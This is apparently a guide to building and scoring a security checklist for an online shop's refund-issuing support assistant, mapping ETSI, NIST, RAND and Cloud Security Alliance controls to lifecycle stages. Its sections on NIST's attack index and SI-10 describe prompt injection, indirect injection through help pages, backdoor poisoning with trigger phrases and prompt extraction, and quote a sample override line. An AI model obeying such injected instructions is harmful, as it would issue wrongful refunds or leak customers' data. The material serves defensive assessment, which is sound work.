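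| Restoring a known good state: 5.2.1-3.1 | Recover | Protect, with backups |
| Risks from bought-in components: 5.1.2-4, 5.2.3-2, 5.2.3-2.1 | Govern | Identify |
| Human oversight: 5.1.4-1, 5.1.4-2, 5.1.4-3 | Protect | Detect |
| Reviewing infrastructure against risk appetite: 5.1.3-4 | Detect | Govern |
| Disposal of data and models: 5.5.1-1, 5.5.1-2 | Identify | Protect |
| Whether the system's use suits its training data: 5.1.2-5 | Protect | Govern |
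| Audit trail of operation: 5.1.2-3 | Protect | Identify |
| Audit trail of design: 5.2.4-1 | Identify | Protect |

Disposal is the least intuitive placement. It goes under Identify, following ID.AM-08, the CSF 2.0 subcategory on managing assets throughout their life cycles, although many people would call deleting old data a form of protection.

Detect, Respond and Recover have few provisions whichever choices are made. Even if both plans and all three oversight provisions moved to these functions, they would have 11 provisions between them, only 15% of the total. The balance between the other functions is less certain, because moving the user notices would reduce Protect from 32 provisions to 25 and raise Govern from 9 to 16.

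### Reading the empty cells

Sixteen of the 30 cells are empty. Eight of them seem to be real gaps for a system like the shop's assistant:

| Empty cell | What is missing | Item the shop could add |
|---|---|---|
| Govern, deployment | A decision to release | A named manager approved the release after receiving the test results |
| Govern, maintenance | A review of accepted risks | The directors reviewed the limit on refund losses within the past year |
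| Govern, end of life | The supplier's duties after the contract | The contract requires the supplier to delete the shop's tickets within 30 days of its end |
| Protect, end of life | Removal of access | The refund service rejects the retired assistant's credentials |
| Detect, development | Monitoring of training | The engineer on duty receives an alert when an account outside the fine-tuning team opens the ticket dataset |
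| Respond, development | Handling an attack before release | Staff can stop a fine-tuning run and lock its data within 30 minutes |
| Respond, maintenance | Practice in containing an incident | Staff have practised withdrawing the model within the past six months |
| Recover, maintenance | Tests of a restored system | Every model restored in the past year passed the release tests before customers used it |

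Other frameworks support some of these judgements. NIST's CSF 2.0 includes plans for what happens after a supplier relationship ends (GV.SC-10). RAND recommends watching for anomalies in a model's training loss, a measure of its errors during training, because they may indicate poisoning. This check would go in the Detect row of the development column.

Three more cells, all under deployment, are empty because ETSI put the relevant provisions in other phases. The provisions on testing before release (Identify) and restoring a known good state (Recover) are in development, and monitoring (Detect) is in maintenance. The shop should check all of these before launch but doesn't need new provisions for them.

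The remaining five cells can stay empty. During design there is no system yet to contain or restore, so Respond and Recover need no checks. Once the shop has deleted a retired assistant, there is nothing left to monitor, and a copy that staff could restore would mean the disposal had failed. If someone finds a forgotten copy later, the shop's general incident process can deal with it.

A filled cell can also mislead. Counting the two disposal provisions as Protect would fill the end-of-life cell in the Protect row, but the old account could still issue refunds.

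### Controls that recur at every stage

The item "A named manager answers for the assistant's security" has no obvious column because it matters throughout the assistant's life. Many controls have the same problem. The lifecycle guidance in RAND's *AI Security Guide and Risk Assessment Tool* (Hodgson, Schwindt and colleagues, 2026) has a table of 15 control families across four stages. Of its 60 cells, 54 have a tick, and 11 families appear in every stage. The six blanks are output monitoring and secure deployment processes in the design stage, runtime monitoring in design and development, and decommissioning in development and deployment.

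A table that is 90% full doesn't help an assessor decide what to check on a particular day. But RAND repeats the families as "intentional redundancy", because organisations have to apply the same safeguard differently at each stage and a gap at any stage can undermine the whole system.

Access control is a good example:

| Stage | What RAND's access controls protect |
|---|---|
| Design | Sensitive data |
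| Develop | Model repositories and training environments |
| Deploy | Model weights |
| Operate | Keys, credentials and certificates |

These controls need different evidence, because a shop that restricts access to its tickets may still leave a password for the refund service in a shared folder.

Some of the repetition has no such justification. RAND's full list for the operate stage has one table for internal use of a model and another for external products. Of the 23 controls in the internal table, 19 are also in the external one, with the same wording apart from one abbreviation. A control on keeping a central inventory of models in use appears in both tables and in RAND's list for the deploy stage. The control on keys and credentials is also in RAND's *Baseline Security Controls*, with the same code and wording. An assessor who used all these lists would collect some evidence several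 times and might record conflicting results.

ETSI's standard has the opposite weakness. Its explicit provisions on access are all under design and development (5.1.2-6, 5.2.1-4, 5.2.2-1 and 5.2.2-3). Someone who reads only the maintenance phase would find no reminder to check who still has access, even though people change jobs and tools gain permissions after launch.

### Three remedies compared

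One remedy is to repeat an item with wording specific to each stage. For access control, the shop would have five items:

- Design: *The approved design lists every service that the assistant's account may call.*
- Development: *Only the fine-tuning team can open the ticket dataset.*
- Deployment: *Only the release script can change the model files on the servers that answer customers.*
- Maintenance: *Everyone who can edit the standing instructions works on the assistant.*
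- End of life: *The refund service rejects the retired assistant's credentials.*

The shop could instead list a single item: *Only people and programs on the approved access list can use the assistant's data, model and tools.* It could mark this item "continuous", a label NIST also uses. Or it could name the events that require a new check, such as a change of staff, a new tool or the retirement of a version, and have each check expire after six months.

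To see how the choice affects missed checks, suppose the assistant launches in March. The shop checks each stage-specific item once, when its stage begins. It checks the continuous item at launch and at the annual review the following March. It checks the event-triggered item at launch, after each event and whenever its result expires.

| Problem | Five stage-specific items | One continuous item | One item with events |
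|---|---|---|---|
| May: an engineer changes teams but can still open the tickets | Missed | Found after ten months | Found in May |
| July: a new tool gives the assistant access to every customer record | Missed | Found after eight months | Found in July |
| September: an engineer quietly gives a contractor access to the model files | Missed | Found after six months | Found in November |
| November: the shop retires a version, but its account still works | Found in November | Found after four months | Found in November |

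These results follow from the assumed schedule, not from measurements of real assessments. An organisation that regularly rechecked its stage-specific items would do better. "Continuous" would be the best option if a program compared the real permissions with the approved list every night. The label is risky when a person does the checking, because it sets no deadline.

Using the item with events, the shop finds the September problem only because the retirement in November prompts it to recheck the whole access list. Otherwise, it would not have checked again until the July result expired in January.

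Repetition also makes a list much longer. RAND's table would produce 54 items if every tick became an item, compared with 15 if each family were listed once.

A single item for all access is too broad, however. If the assessor marks it false, the result doesn't show whether the tickets, the model or the refund service is exposed. The best compromise is to divide items by what they protect and give each one its own events. For access control, the shop would need four:

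| What the item protects | Events that require a new check |
|---|---|
| Ticket dataset | Someone joins or leaves the fine-tuning team |
| Model files | A change to the release script, or a change of staff who manage the servers |
| Standing instructions | Someone with editing rights changes jobs |
| Refund service and other tools | A new tool, a wider permission or the retirement of a version |

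This version has one line fewer than the stage-specific one and would catch the same problems as the single item with events, although it might not catch the September problem until the expiry date. Each item goes in the column where it first falls due and stays there when a later event reopens it. The item on the named manager, for example, first falls due in the design stage, and the shop checks it again whenever that manager leaves.

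The *AI Controls Matrix*, a catalogue from the cloud security industry body Cloud Security Alliance, also lists each control once and labels it by owner, relevant lifecycle stages and type of threat, among other things. Version 1.1 has 247 control objectives in 18 domains (Cloud Security Alliance, 2026). The Cloud Security Alliance's *Introducing the CSA AI Controls Matrix* lists six lifecycle phases, from preparation to service retirement. If every control applied in every phase, listing them separately for each phase would take 1,482 lines. Labels keep the list short and let an assessor filter it by stage, but a stage label alone doesn't show when a result has gone out of date. An organisation that borrows these controls should therefore add its own events and expiry dates.

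### A questionnaire that grows with the system

A checklist can also add items as a system moves through its lifecycle, as the questionnaire in *Evolving AI Risk Management* does. The questionnaire is part of a maturity model, a tool that helps an organisation judge how well developed its practices are and plan improvements.

The questionnaire has 14 statements for planning and design. Another 35 apply once data collection and model building begin, and 10 more apply from deployment. The earlier statements remain in use, so the running totals are 14, 49 and 59. The paper's stated total is 60, but its appendix contains 59. The statements are grouped under nine topics, and an evaluator in a hurry can score the topics instead of the individual statements.

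Each statement describes something an organisation does, such as regularly evaluating and documenting the system's security and resilience. Nearly all also have codes for the matching AI RMF subcategories, so the questionnaire can work as a grid of functions and stages. All 14 planning statements come from the Map or Govern functions. Measure and Manage first appear when there is data or a model to examine.

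Evaluators score each statement from 1 to 5 and give their evidence. They rate three qualities as low, medium or high: how much of the relevant guidance the activity covers, how robust it is, and how many kinds of people contribute to it. Robust activities are regular, systematic and properly staffed, among other things. A low rating is worth one point, a medium rating two and a high rating three:

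| Total points | Score |
|---|---|
| 9 | 5 |
| 8 | 4 |
| 6 or 7 | 3 |
| 4 or 5 | 2 |
| 3 | 1 |

If the shop tested its assistant thoroughly and regularly but consulted only its own engineers, it might receive two high ratings and one low one, for a total of seven points and a score of 3. If the scores are then averaged for each AI RMF function, a high average for Govern and low averages elsewhere may mean that the organisation has written policies that nobody follows.

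For a security assessment, the questionnaire's structure is more useful than its statements, because only two of the 59 statements mention security by name. The questionnaire also measures processes rather than their success, so the shop could score well for testing its refund limit even if the tests showed that the limit did not work.

With the same cumulative approach, an assessor would check 26 ETSI provisions at the end of design, 57 after development, 62 by deployment and 70 during maintenance. This suits gates, because an item overlooked at an earlier stage can still be dangerous. Between gates, the shop needs to recheck only the items that have expired or that an event has reopened.

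The questionnaire has had little visible development since. Its only direct successor seems to be *A Flexible Maturity Model for AI Governance* by Dotan, Blili-Hamelin and colleagues (2024), published in July 2024 by IEEE-USA, the US arm of an international engineering association. This edition kept the options to adjust the questionnaire for detail, lifecycle stage and number of AI systems. The original paper described ongoing work in which groups of evaluators would try the model, and warned that its current scoring guidelines would probably lead to "vast variations" between them. Without results from such trials, an organisation should not assume that two evaluators would score the same system similarly.

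## Mapping existing security controls onto the checklist

Few organisations start with an empty checklist. The online shop had staff logins, backups and account reviews long before it had an assistant, and many of these measures protect the assistant too. The assessor has to find out which of them already cover it, which need changing and what is missing:

| What the shop already does | How far it covers the assistant | What the assessor does |
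|---|---|---|
| Staff need a password and a phone code for every internal tool | Covers the form for editing the standing instructions | Confirms that the form uses the same login |
| A manager reviews every staff account each quarter | Leaves out accounts that programs use | Asks the shop to add the assistant's account |
| The website rejects malformed entries in its forms | Does not stop a hostile instruction written in ordinary sentences | Looks for a different control |
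| Nothing about the origin of training text | Missing | Writes a new check item |

Missing controls are the hardest to find because no existing policy or record mentions them. NIST's method for AI systems therefore starts from a list of attacks and works back to the controls.

### The catalogue, its baselines and overlays

NIST's *Security and Privacy Controls for Information Systems and Organizations* (2020), usually known as SP 800-53, is a catalogue of controls against hostile attacks, human errors, natural disasters and other risks. Each control's code begins with an abbreviation of its family, such as AC for access control or SI for system and information integrity. An entry states a requirement and then discusses it. Many entries have enhancements, which are additions numbered in brackets, so AC-06(07) is the seventh enhancement of AC-06. Requirements often contain blanks for the organisation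 to fill in, such as how often it will review accounts.

A companion publication, SP 800-53B, sets baselines of controls for low-, moderate- and high-impact systems. The impact level depends on how much harm a loss of confidentiality, integrity or availability could do, and "moderate" means serious harm. An organisation that follows the low baseline may lack controls that guidance for AI assumes are in place. For example, Open Security Architecture's *SI-10 Information Input Validation*, a copy of one catalogue entry, lists input validation only in the moderate and high baselines.

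An overlay adapts the catalogue or a baseline to a particular kind of system. According to NIST's *COSAiS Use Cases*, overlay writers can select controls, modify them, add guidance and fill in any values the controls leave blank. The AI overlays are voluntary, and NIST invites organisations to use as many or as few of the suggestions as they find relevant.

### The attacks that NIST starts from

The list of attacks comes from *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), a NIST report also known as AI 100-2. The report separates predictive AI, which classifies things or forecasts outcomes, from generative AI, which produces text, images or other content. It also classifies attacks by their stage and by the attacker's goals, access and knowledge. An index sorts the attacks by goal and numbers each one, so an assessor can refer to an attack without having to settle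 on a name.

These five entries from the generative index are especially relevant to the shop's assistant:

| Attack | Number | What it could mean for the shop |
|---|---|---|
| Prompt injection | NISTAML.018 | A customer types text that overrides the standing instructions |
| Indirect prompt injection | NISTAML.015 | Somebody hides instructions in a help page |
| Backdoor poisoning | NISTAML.023 | Planted tickets teach the model to obey a trigger phrase |
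| Prompt extraction | NISTAML.035 | A customer gets the assistant to reveal its standing instructions |
| Compromising connected resources | NISTAML.039 | An attacker obtains private data from a service that the assistant can reach |

The difference between the first two affects who is harmed. With indirect prompt injection, the attacker is a third party, and the customer using the assistant is often the victim.

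One attack may need several controls. Prompt injection appears under four of the index's five goals: making the system unavailable, corrupting its behaviour, exposing private information and misusing the model. A limit on refunds helps against corrupted behaviour but does not stop the assistant from revealing an address. The checklist should therefore record the attacker's goal next to the number.

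The mapping should also record the edition. On 9 November 2026, NIST (2026) released a draft with the same title, numbered SP 2400-102, which focuses on attacks on agents and has a separate index for them. Comments are open until 18 December. The shop's assistant can pay out money, so the new index may suit it better than the generative one, but the numbers could change before the draft is final.

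### From attacks to tailored controls

NIST (2026) described its method in an annotated outline, published in January for discussion at a workshop. The outline covers only predictive AI, and its two example uses are forecasting when equipment will need repair and screening job applicants. Applicant screening resembles the shop's situation in that anybody can submit a CV and the organisation later updates the model with the results.

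The method has five parts:

1. Assume that the organisation manages cybersecurity risk already and has put the moderate baseline in place.
2. Match the attacks and mitigations in AI 100-2 to SP 800-53 controls.
3. Flag the controls that the moderate baseline already contains.
4. Tailor each control by filling in blanks, changing the requirement or adding to the discussion.
5. Tag each control with the stages where it applies: model training, deployment, maintenance or "continuous".

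Flagging a control in step 3 does not remove it from the overlay. Five of the 11 controls that NIST worked out as examples are in the moderate baseline, and all five still have advice specific to AI:

| Control | In moderate baseline | Stage | Attacks it refers to |
|---|---|---|---|
| AC-06 Least privilege | Yes | Continuous | Model poisoning, data poisoning |
| CM-02 Baseline configuration | Yes | Training, maintenance | Targeted poisoning, model poisoning |
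| CM-04 Impact analyses | Yes | Continuous | Evasion |
| RA-05 Vulnerability scanning | Yes | Continuous | Targeted poisoning, model poisoning |
| SA-11(02) Threat modelling | No | Training, deployment | Data poisoning, evasion, supply-chain attacks |
| SA-15(01) Quality metrics | No | Training, deployment | Evasion |
| SA-15(08) Reuse of threat information | No | Training, deployment, maintenance | Evasion |
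| SC-05(03) Monitoring for denial of service | No | Deployment, maintenance | Model extraction |
| SC-07(10) Preventing exfiltration | No | Deployment, maintenance | Model extraction and other privacy attacks |
| SI-03(08) Detecting unauthorised commands | No | Continuous | Model poisoning |
| SI-04(02) Automated monitoring | Yes | Continuous | Model extraction |

All six controls from outside the baseline are enhancements, and NIST assumes that the organisation already has the basic control underneath each one. An assessor cannot assume this. The advice on SC-05(03), for example, builds on denial-of-service monitoring that an organisation may not have on its ordinary servers. NIST asked reviewers for other ways to decide which controls to assume are in place.

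All 11 examples add to the discussion, and none changes the wording of a requirement. Only RA-05 also fills in a blank, suggesting vulnerability scans at deployment, after significant changes to the model or pipeline, and at intervals based on risk. This gives a "continuous" control the events and expiry dates it needs. For the other ten, the assessor has to turn advice such as "organisations consider" into claims that evidence can confirm or refute.

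The attack numbers also need checking, because counting them as they stand would give a misleading measure of coverage. NIST ties monitoring for denial of service to model extraction, although the index has an entry for energy-latency attacks, which slow a model down or waste its computing power. The discussion of SI-04(02) names poisoning and evasion, but the control refers only to model extraction. Together, the 11 examples refer to ten of the 15 specific attacks in the predictive index, but to neither of the two backdoor attacks. NIST calls the list incomplete and proposes another 48 controls without working them out, so these figures don't show what the finished overlay will cover.

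NIST's tags also leave out design and the end of a system's life. An assessor who uses ETSI's phases can put training controls under development, but needs separate items for matters such as the retired assistant's credentials.

### The planned series

NIST plans five volumes, with the common method in the first and one kind of AI use in each of the others:

| Volume | Subject | Relevance to the shop |
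|---|---|---|
| IR 8605 | Overview and method | Explains how to use the rest |
| IR 8605A | Using and fine-tuning predictive AI | Would cover a model that scores orders for fraud |
| IR 8605B | Adapting and using generative AI | The closest match for the assistant |
| IR 8605C | Controls for AI developers | Mainly for the model's supplier |
| IR 8605D | Using agents, alone or in groups | Relevant because the assistant issues refunds |

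An organisation can use several volumes together. NIST first aimed to publish a draft overlay early in the US fiscal year 2026, which began in October 2025. In its January outline, it moved the first two drafts to the third quarter, April to June 2026, and planned to finish the series in 2027 if resources allowed. That outline was still the newest overlay text on the project page when NIST updated the page on 20 October 2026 to reflect its new name, and no draft of IR 8605 seems to have appeared since. For now, an organisation has to apply the method itself, using the generative index.

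### AC-06: a control that needs extending

AC-06 is a good control to start with because its purpose applies to AI almost unchanged. NIST's catalogue requires organisations to give users and "processes acting on behalf of users" only the access they need for their assigned tasks. The assistant is one of these processes.

The shop already has evidence for AC-06 from its quarterly account review. The assessor should check which accounts the review covers before accepting it as evidence. If it covers only people's accounts, the control exists but does not yet cover the assistant.

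In the outline, NIST extends AC-06 to services, agents, models and pipelines. Organisations should consider giving each training pipeline and each service that runs a model its own identity, and limiting each account to particular data, model files and computing resources. The shop's review should therefore show separate accounts for the assistant and the fine-tuning script. If both used one account, an attacker who took control of the assistant could also read every ticket in the training data.

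For an assistant that issues refunds, prompt injection is a bigger concern than poisoning, which the outline associates with AC-06. Vassilev and colleagues report that current models remain highly vulnerable to direct prompt injection. One approach they describe is to assume the model will produce malicious output and design the system accordingly. For the shop, this means asking what the assistant's account could do if a customer controlled every word the model wrote.

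An item restricting the account to the help-page search and the refund service gives only partial protection, because the refund service may accept a request for any order, including somebody else's. Enhancement AC-06(08) addresses a version of this problem. It requires organisations to prevent chosen software from running with more privileges than the person using it, since that person could otherwise gain those privileges indirectly. Applied literally, it would ban the assistant's refunds, because customers cannot normally issue refunds to themselves. The shop can keep the purpose of the enhancement by letting the assistant exceed a customer's rights only to refund that customer's own orders.

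The finished line of the checklist, assuming that customers sign in before they ask for a refund, could look like this:

| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Check item | The refund service rejects every request from the assistant for an order that the signed-in customer did not place |
| Source | AC-06, adapted with AC-06(08) |
| Function | Protect (PR.AA-05) |
| Stage | Deployment |
| Attacks | Prompt injection (NISTAML.018), indirect prompt injection (NISTAML.015) |
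| Owner | Payments engineer |
| Evidence | Test with two customer accounts, and a reading of the code |
| Reopened by | A change to the refund service or login system, or a new tool |

For the test, the assessor signs in as one customer and uses the assistant's credentials to request a refund on another customer's order. The assessor must also read the code to check that the refund service gets the customer's identity from the login session. If the model supplies the identity in its request, hostile text could cause it to supply a different one.

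### SI-10: a control that fits only in places

SI-10 requires an organisation to check that information entering a system is valid. The catalogue's discussion mentions character sets, length, numerical ranges and acceptable values. If a field accepts numbers from 1 to 100, then 387 and "abc" are invalid. The shop's website already checks its order forms this way, so someone filling in a table of controls might well mark SI-10 as covering prompts.

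A hostile prompt can be valid text. "Ignore the refund policy for this order" has ordinary length and characters, so no range check would reject it. Whether it is dangerous depends on what the model does with it.

SI-10(06), the enhancement on injection prevention, seems closer. Conventional software can prevent many injection attacks with a parameterised interface, which sends commands and data separately. For example, when a customer searches for a product, the website sends the database a fixed command with a blank for the search text, and sends the text separately. The database treats that text only as data, even if it looks like a command.

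A language model has no equivalent separation. As Vassilev and colleagues explain, generative models combine the channels for data and instructions, so text in a help page can act as an instruction. Developers can put markers around a customer's message or tell the model to treat it carefully, but this only makes the model less likely to follow instructions in the message. A second model can screen messages for attacks, but attackers can get past that model too, and it may fail on the same messages as the first.

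SI-10 works much better at other points in the same system:

| Input | Fit with SI-10 | Possible check item |
|---|---|---|
| Customer's message to the model | Weak: catches odd formats, not hostile meaning | The chat service rejects messages longer than 4,000 characters |
| Help page to the model | Partial: SI-10(05) allows only trusted sources | The search returns only pages that the support team has approved |
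| Model's request to the refund service | Strong: the request has fixed fields | The refund service rejects every amount that is not a number above zero |

The last item treats the model's output as untrusted input to ordinary software. For example, it would stop a negative refund, which a badly written payment program might process as a charge.

Against hostile messages, the shop has to rely on a minimum catch rate for its filter and on limits to the damage from attacks that get through. In June 2026, NIST (2026) announced a mathematical proof that applies the logic behind Kurt Gödel's incompleteness theorems to AI and supports moving AI security to continuous monitoring and updating. One successful test before launch is therefore not enough to mark a checklist item about a filter as satisfied.

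Another catalogue control, SI-15, requires organisations to check that a program's output matches what they expect. It could help against prompt extraction if the shop compares each reply with the standing instructions and blocks any that repeats them. But an exact comparison would miss a translation or paraphrase, and Vassilev and colleagues note that nobody has yet proved that such defences are rigorous. They also cite research where a few fixed queries extracted more than 60% of prompts for some combinations of model and dataset. The shop should therefore keep passwords and other secrets out of the standing instructions.

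### Stating the strength of a match

A table that simply places SI-10 next to "prompt injection" hides all of these differences. NIST's IR 8477, a 2024 guide to mapping one document onto another, offers a more precise method based on set theory. The assessor treats each statement as a set of requirements and records how the two sets relate. The following examples compare existing controls with check items:

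| Relation of control to item | Existing control | Check item | Can the shop reuse its evidence? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equal | The refund service records every rejected request | The refund service records every rejected request | Yes |
| Superset | Every internal tool requires a phone code | The form for editing standing instructions requires a phone code | Yes |
| Subset | A manager reviews every staff account each quarter | A manager reviews every account each quarter, including those of programs | Only for staff accounts |
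| Intersecting | All text boxes on the website reject hidden characters | All text that reaches the model is free of hidden characters | Only for customers' messages |
| None | Visitors sign in at the office | Every ticket in the fine-tuning data has passed a documented review | No |

Only "equal" and "superset" mean that the control covers the whole item. In the intersecting example, the control also applies to text boxes unrelated to the assistant but misses help pages, which reach the model without passing through a text box.

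The direction of the comparison has to stay the same throughout the table. If one person compares the control with the item and another compares the item with the control, "subset" and "superset" swap, and partial coverage looks like full coverage.

IR 8477 also calls for the reason behind each relation, which can be similar wording, similar meaning or a similar result. This helps with SI-10, because "validate the input" has much the same wording for a web form and a prompt but different results. Software rejects an invalid number every time, while a filter for hostile prompts catches only some of them. When the reasons conflict, a security checklist should go by the result.

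Even an equal relation shows only that two statements set the same requirement. The evidence for the existing control may come from a different system. If the shop tested its phone codes on the accounting software, the assessor still has to test them on the form for editing the standing instructions.

### When two crosswalks are joined

Organisations often save time by joining existing crosswalks. But even if one table relates control A to outcome B, and another relates B to check item C, A may not cover C.

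Cloudaware's *SI-10 Information Input Validation*, a software vendor's reference page, relates SI-10 to PR.DS-10 in CSF 2.0. That subcategory concerns the confidentiality, integrity and availability of data in use. The link is reasonable, because rejecting malformed input helps to keep data correct. Now suppose the shop's own checklist has this item under PR.DS-10:

- *No reply in the release tests contains another customer's personal details.*

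This link is also reasonable, but a program that joined the two tables would wrongly report that SI-10 covers the item. SI-10 relates to PR.DS-10 mainly through integrity, while the item is about confidentiality. Even if the shop rejected every malformed order number, its assistant could still reveal addresses from old tickets.

The set relations show when joining tables is safe:

| A and B | B and C | What follows for A and C |
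|---|---|---|
| A equals or contains B | B equals or contains C | A covers all of C |
| A equals or contains B | B intersects C | A covers at least part of C |
| A intersects B | B contains C | A may cover all, part or none of C |
| A is a subset of B | B contains C | A may cover all, part or none of C |

The last two rows are common with broad outcomes such as those in CSF 2.0, because many specific but unrelated controls and check items fit under the same outcome. Cloudaware's page also links items without specifying how they are related. It lists PR.DS-10 alongside the version of SI-10 in FedRAMP, the US government's security programme for cloud services, so readers can't distinguish a loose connection from a near-identical control.

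Joined tables are still useful for finding candidate controls. The assessor can then compare each candidate directly with the check item and record the relation between them before giving the control any credit.

### Two other mappings, and who does what

MITRE's SAFE-AI framework, published in April 2025, also connects AI threats to SP 800-53. It draws threats from sources including MITRE's ATLAS catalogue and identifies the controls they affect. The Cloud Security Alliance's AI Controls Matrix maps its own controls to documents such as ISO/IEC 42001, an international standard for managing AI in an organisation.

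| | SAFE-AI | AI Controls Matrix |
|---|---|---|
| Maps from | Threats to AI systems | The Alliance's own controls |
| Maps to | SP 800-53 controls | Other standards and frameworks |
| Divides the work by | Part of the system: environment, AI platform, model and data | Type of organisation, among other labels |

SAFE-AI is a better fit for an organisation that already organises its evidence by SP 800-53, because the assessor can go straight from a threat to the existing file on a control. However, SAFE-AI divides items by part of the system, which does not show who is responsible for each one, so the assessor has to add an owner. For the shop's assistant, "model" includes work by both companies, because the supplier trained the original model and the shop fine-tuned it.

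The AI Controls Matrix addresses ownership more directly. It distinguishes between cloud providers, model providers, companies that combine models and tools into a service, and companies that offer an application to users. It can also mark a control as shared among them. The shop is mainly an application provider, but it also takes on some of a model provider's work by fine-tuning.

Shared controls need particular care, since each company may assume that the other is doing the work. If the supplier hosts the model, for instance, both companies may store customers' messages. A single item about deleting old messages could pass because the shop clears its own log, while the supplier keeps copies for years. Two items make the division clear:

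- *The shop's message log contains nothing older than 12 months.* The assessor looks for the oldest entry.
- *The supplier's contract requires it to delete the shop's customer messages within 30 days.* The assessor reads the signed contract.

The second item shows only that the supplier promised to delete the messages. To check whether it does, the shop needs evidence from the supplier, such as an independent audit report that covers deletion, and a third checklist item that names the report.

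## Carrying out and scoring an assessment

Until somebody compares its items with evidence, a checklist contains only claims. An assessment of the online shop's support assistant takes seven steps:

1. Draw the boundary of the system.
2. Record who is responsible for each part.
3. Select the items that apply.
4. Collect evidence.
5. Decide whether each item is true.
6. Report the findings.
7. Set the date or event for the next check.

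The first three need as much care as the testing, because a mistake there can remove an item before anybody looks for evidence.

### Boundary, responsibility and selection

The boundary contains everything the assessment covers. To find what belongs inside it, the assessor can follow one refund from the customer's first message to the payment and write down every program, file and account involved. Following one support ticket from the inbox to the fine-tuned model adds the dataset, the training script and the release script.

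Parts outside the boundary, such as the supplier's training data, go on a separate list with the reason for leaving them out. Connections that cross the boundary are included, so the assessment covers the credentials the shop uses to reach its payment company, even if it does not cover the payment company's servers.

Each part then needs an owner, as in the grid, and a separate assessor. The European Commission's *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (2026) explains a similar separation for companies whose general-purpose models pose systemic risk. Under the code, these companies have to allocate responsibility for overseeing risk, owning it, supporting and monitoring its management, and providing assurance. The shop has no such duty, but it can apply the same idea. The payments engineer owns the refund limit, so somebody else should decide whether the limit works.

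That person could be an employee or an outsider. *How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function* (Gomez, Buick and colleagues, 2025) compares the options for developers of the most advanced models. Employees know the systems and can see sensitive material without it leaving the company, but people outside the company may doubt their independence. An external firm looks more independent but knows less about how the company works. Gomez and colleagues favour an internal head of audit who brings in specialists, although this takes more coordination. At the shop, someone from another team could check the documents and a hired tester could attack the assistant.

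The assessor filters the checklist by lifecycle stage, then adds any items whose results have expired or that a recent event has reopened. For example, the item "The refund service rejects the retired assistant's credentials" does not apply until the shop retires a version of the assistant. The assessor records the reason for each item marked "not applicable". The control's owner should not make that decision alone, because removing an item is the easiest way to avoid failing it.

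### Examine, interview and test

NIST's SP 800-53A describes three methods of collecting evidence. Assessors can *examine* evidence by reading, inspecting or observing something, such as a policy, a configuration file or a team at work. They can *interview* the people involved. They can also *test* a system or a person under set conditions and compare the result with the expected one. Assessors also choose how deeply to look and how many examples to cover.

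The right method depends on what the item claims:

| Subject of the claim | Sufficient evidence | Example |
|---|---|---|
| A decision or promise | The document itself | The supplier's contract requires 30 days' notice of a model change |
| Past work | Records from the time | The ticket review ended before fine-tuning began |
| What people know | Interviews | Every engineer on duty knows who can order refunds to be switched off |
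| What people can do | A timed exercise, which is a kind of test | Staff can remove a hostile help page within 30 minutes |
| What the system does under attack | A test, with a reading of the code where possible | The refund service rejects requests above the limit |

A document is enough only for the first two kinds of claim. Auditors distinguish a control's design from its operation, and a written procedure is evidence of design. Gomez and colleagues give the example of Equifax, a credit agency that had risk registers and incident policies but left known vulnerabilities unpatched. Attackers exploited those vulnerabilities in a major data breach in 2017.

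Testing has limits too. If the refund service rejects a request for $101, the test shows only how the service handled that request. Reading the code can reveal an exception that the tester did not try, such as one for orders in another currency. But the code alone does not show that the shop is running that version, so the assessor needs to both test the service and read its code.

Interviews are most useful for finding out where to look. An engineer might mention an undocumented practice, such as support staff using a shared account to pay refunds when the assistant is down. The assessor can then check the account's permissions and use its payment records to find out how often this happens, which the engineer's statement alone would not show.

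When the methods give conflicting results about a system's behaviour, the assessor should go by the test. If the policy requires logs to be kept for a year and a search finds nothing older than 30 days, the item is false, even if everyone interviewed believed the policy was being followed.

### Controls that work only some of the time

Unlike the refund limit, a prompt injection filter catches only some attacks. If the filter uses a language model, it may even block a message once and let the same message through another time. One blocked message is therefore very weak evidence that the filter works.

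Deciding what counts as a failure can also be difficult. ETSI's *Securing Artificial Intelligence; Security Testing of AI* (2024) calls this the test oracle problem, in which testers do not know every correct result in advance. Suppose a hostile message gets the assistant to mention the city where another customer lives. Two testers could disagree about whether this is a leak, so the shop should decide before the test begins. For the filter, it could count every hostile message that reaches the model as a miss, whatever the model then does.

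The number of test messages limits what a pass can mean. Suppose the filter misses a share *p* of hostile messages, and each of *n* test messages is an independent trial. The chance that it blocks all of them is (1 − *p*)^*n*. To find the highest miss rate that is still compatible with a perfect result at 95% confidence, set this chance to 5% and solve for *p*:

*p* = 1 − 0.05^(1/*n*)

For 100 messages, the answer is 2.95%. In other words, a filter that misses about 3% of attacks would still get a perfect result in roughly one test out of 20. Dividing 3 by the number of messages gives nearly the same answer:

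| Messages, all blocked | Highest compatible miss rate |
|---|---|
| 30 | 9.5% |
| 100 | 3.0% |
| 300 | 1.0% |
| 1,000 | 0.3% |
| 3,000 | 0.1% |

If the filter misses one message out of 100, the upper limit rises to 4.7%, and with two misses it is 6.2%. To support a claim that the miss rate is below 1%, the shop needs at least 299 messages and no misses. The checklist should include the number:

- *The filter blocked all 299 hostile messages in the release test.*

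Even this result applies only to attacks like those in the test. Sending one message 299 times would measure only how reliably the filter blocks that message. A varied list is better, but the total can still hide a high miss rate for one kind of attack. If the list has 20 messages for each of five kinds of attack, blocking all 100 is still compatible with a miss rate of up to 13.9% for any one kind.

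Attackers can also keep trying. If the true miss rate is 3% and attempts are independent, an attacker who sends 23 hostile messages has about a 50% chance of getting at least one past the filter, so the shop still needs the refund limit even after the filter passes its test.

Repeating a failed test until it passes makes the result meaningless. A filter with a 3% miss rate has a 4.8% chance of passing a test that requires it to block all 100 messages, but over 12 such tests it has a 44% chance of passing at least once. The report should therefore include every run, and the shop should run another test only after changing the filter. That test should use new messages, because an engineer may have adjusted the filter to block the old ones.

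### Evidence in published schemes

The Cloud Security Alliance released auditing guidelines for its AI Controls Matrix in June 2026, with separate documents for different kinds of organisation. Two of them suit the shop. *AICMv1.1 Auditing Guidelines for Application Providers (AP)* (2026) is for companies that build applications on a model, and *AICMv1.1 Auditing Guidelines for AI Customers (AIC)* (2026) is for organisations that use somebody else's AI.

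Both documents list numbered steps for each control. For input validation, an auditor of an application provider takes six:

1. Verify that the company has documented its process for handling hostile inputs.
2. Check the technical filter against threats such as hostile code and attacks in several languages.
3. Confirm that red teams test the application periodically.
4. Check that their reports lead to improvements.
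5. Verify that the company monitors how well the filter works.
6. Check that it reviews the filter as threats change.

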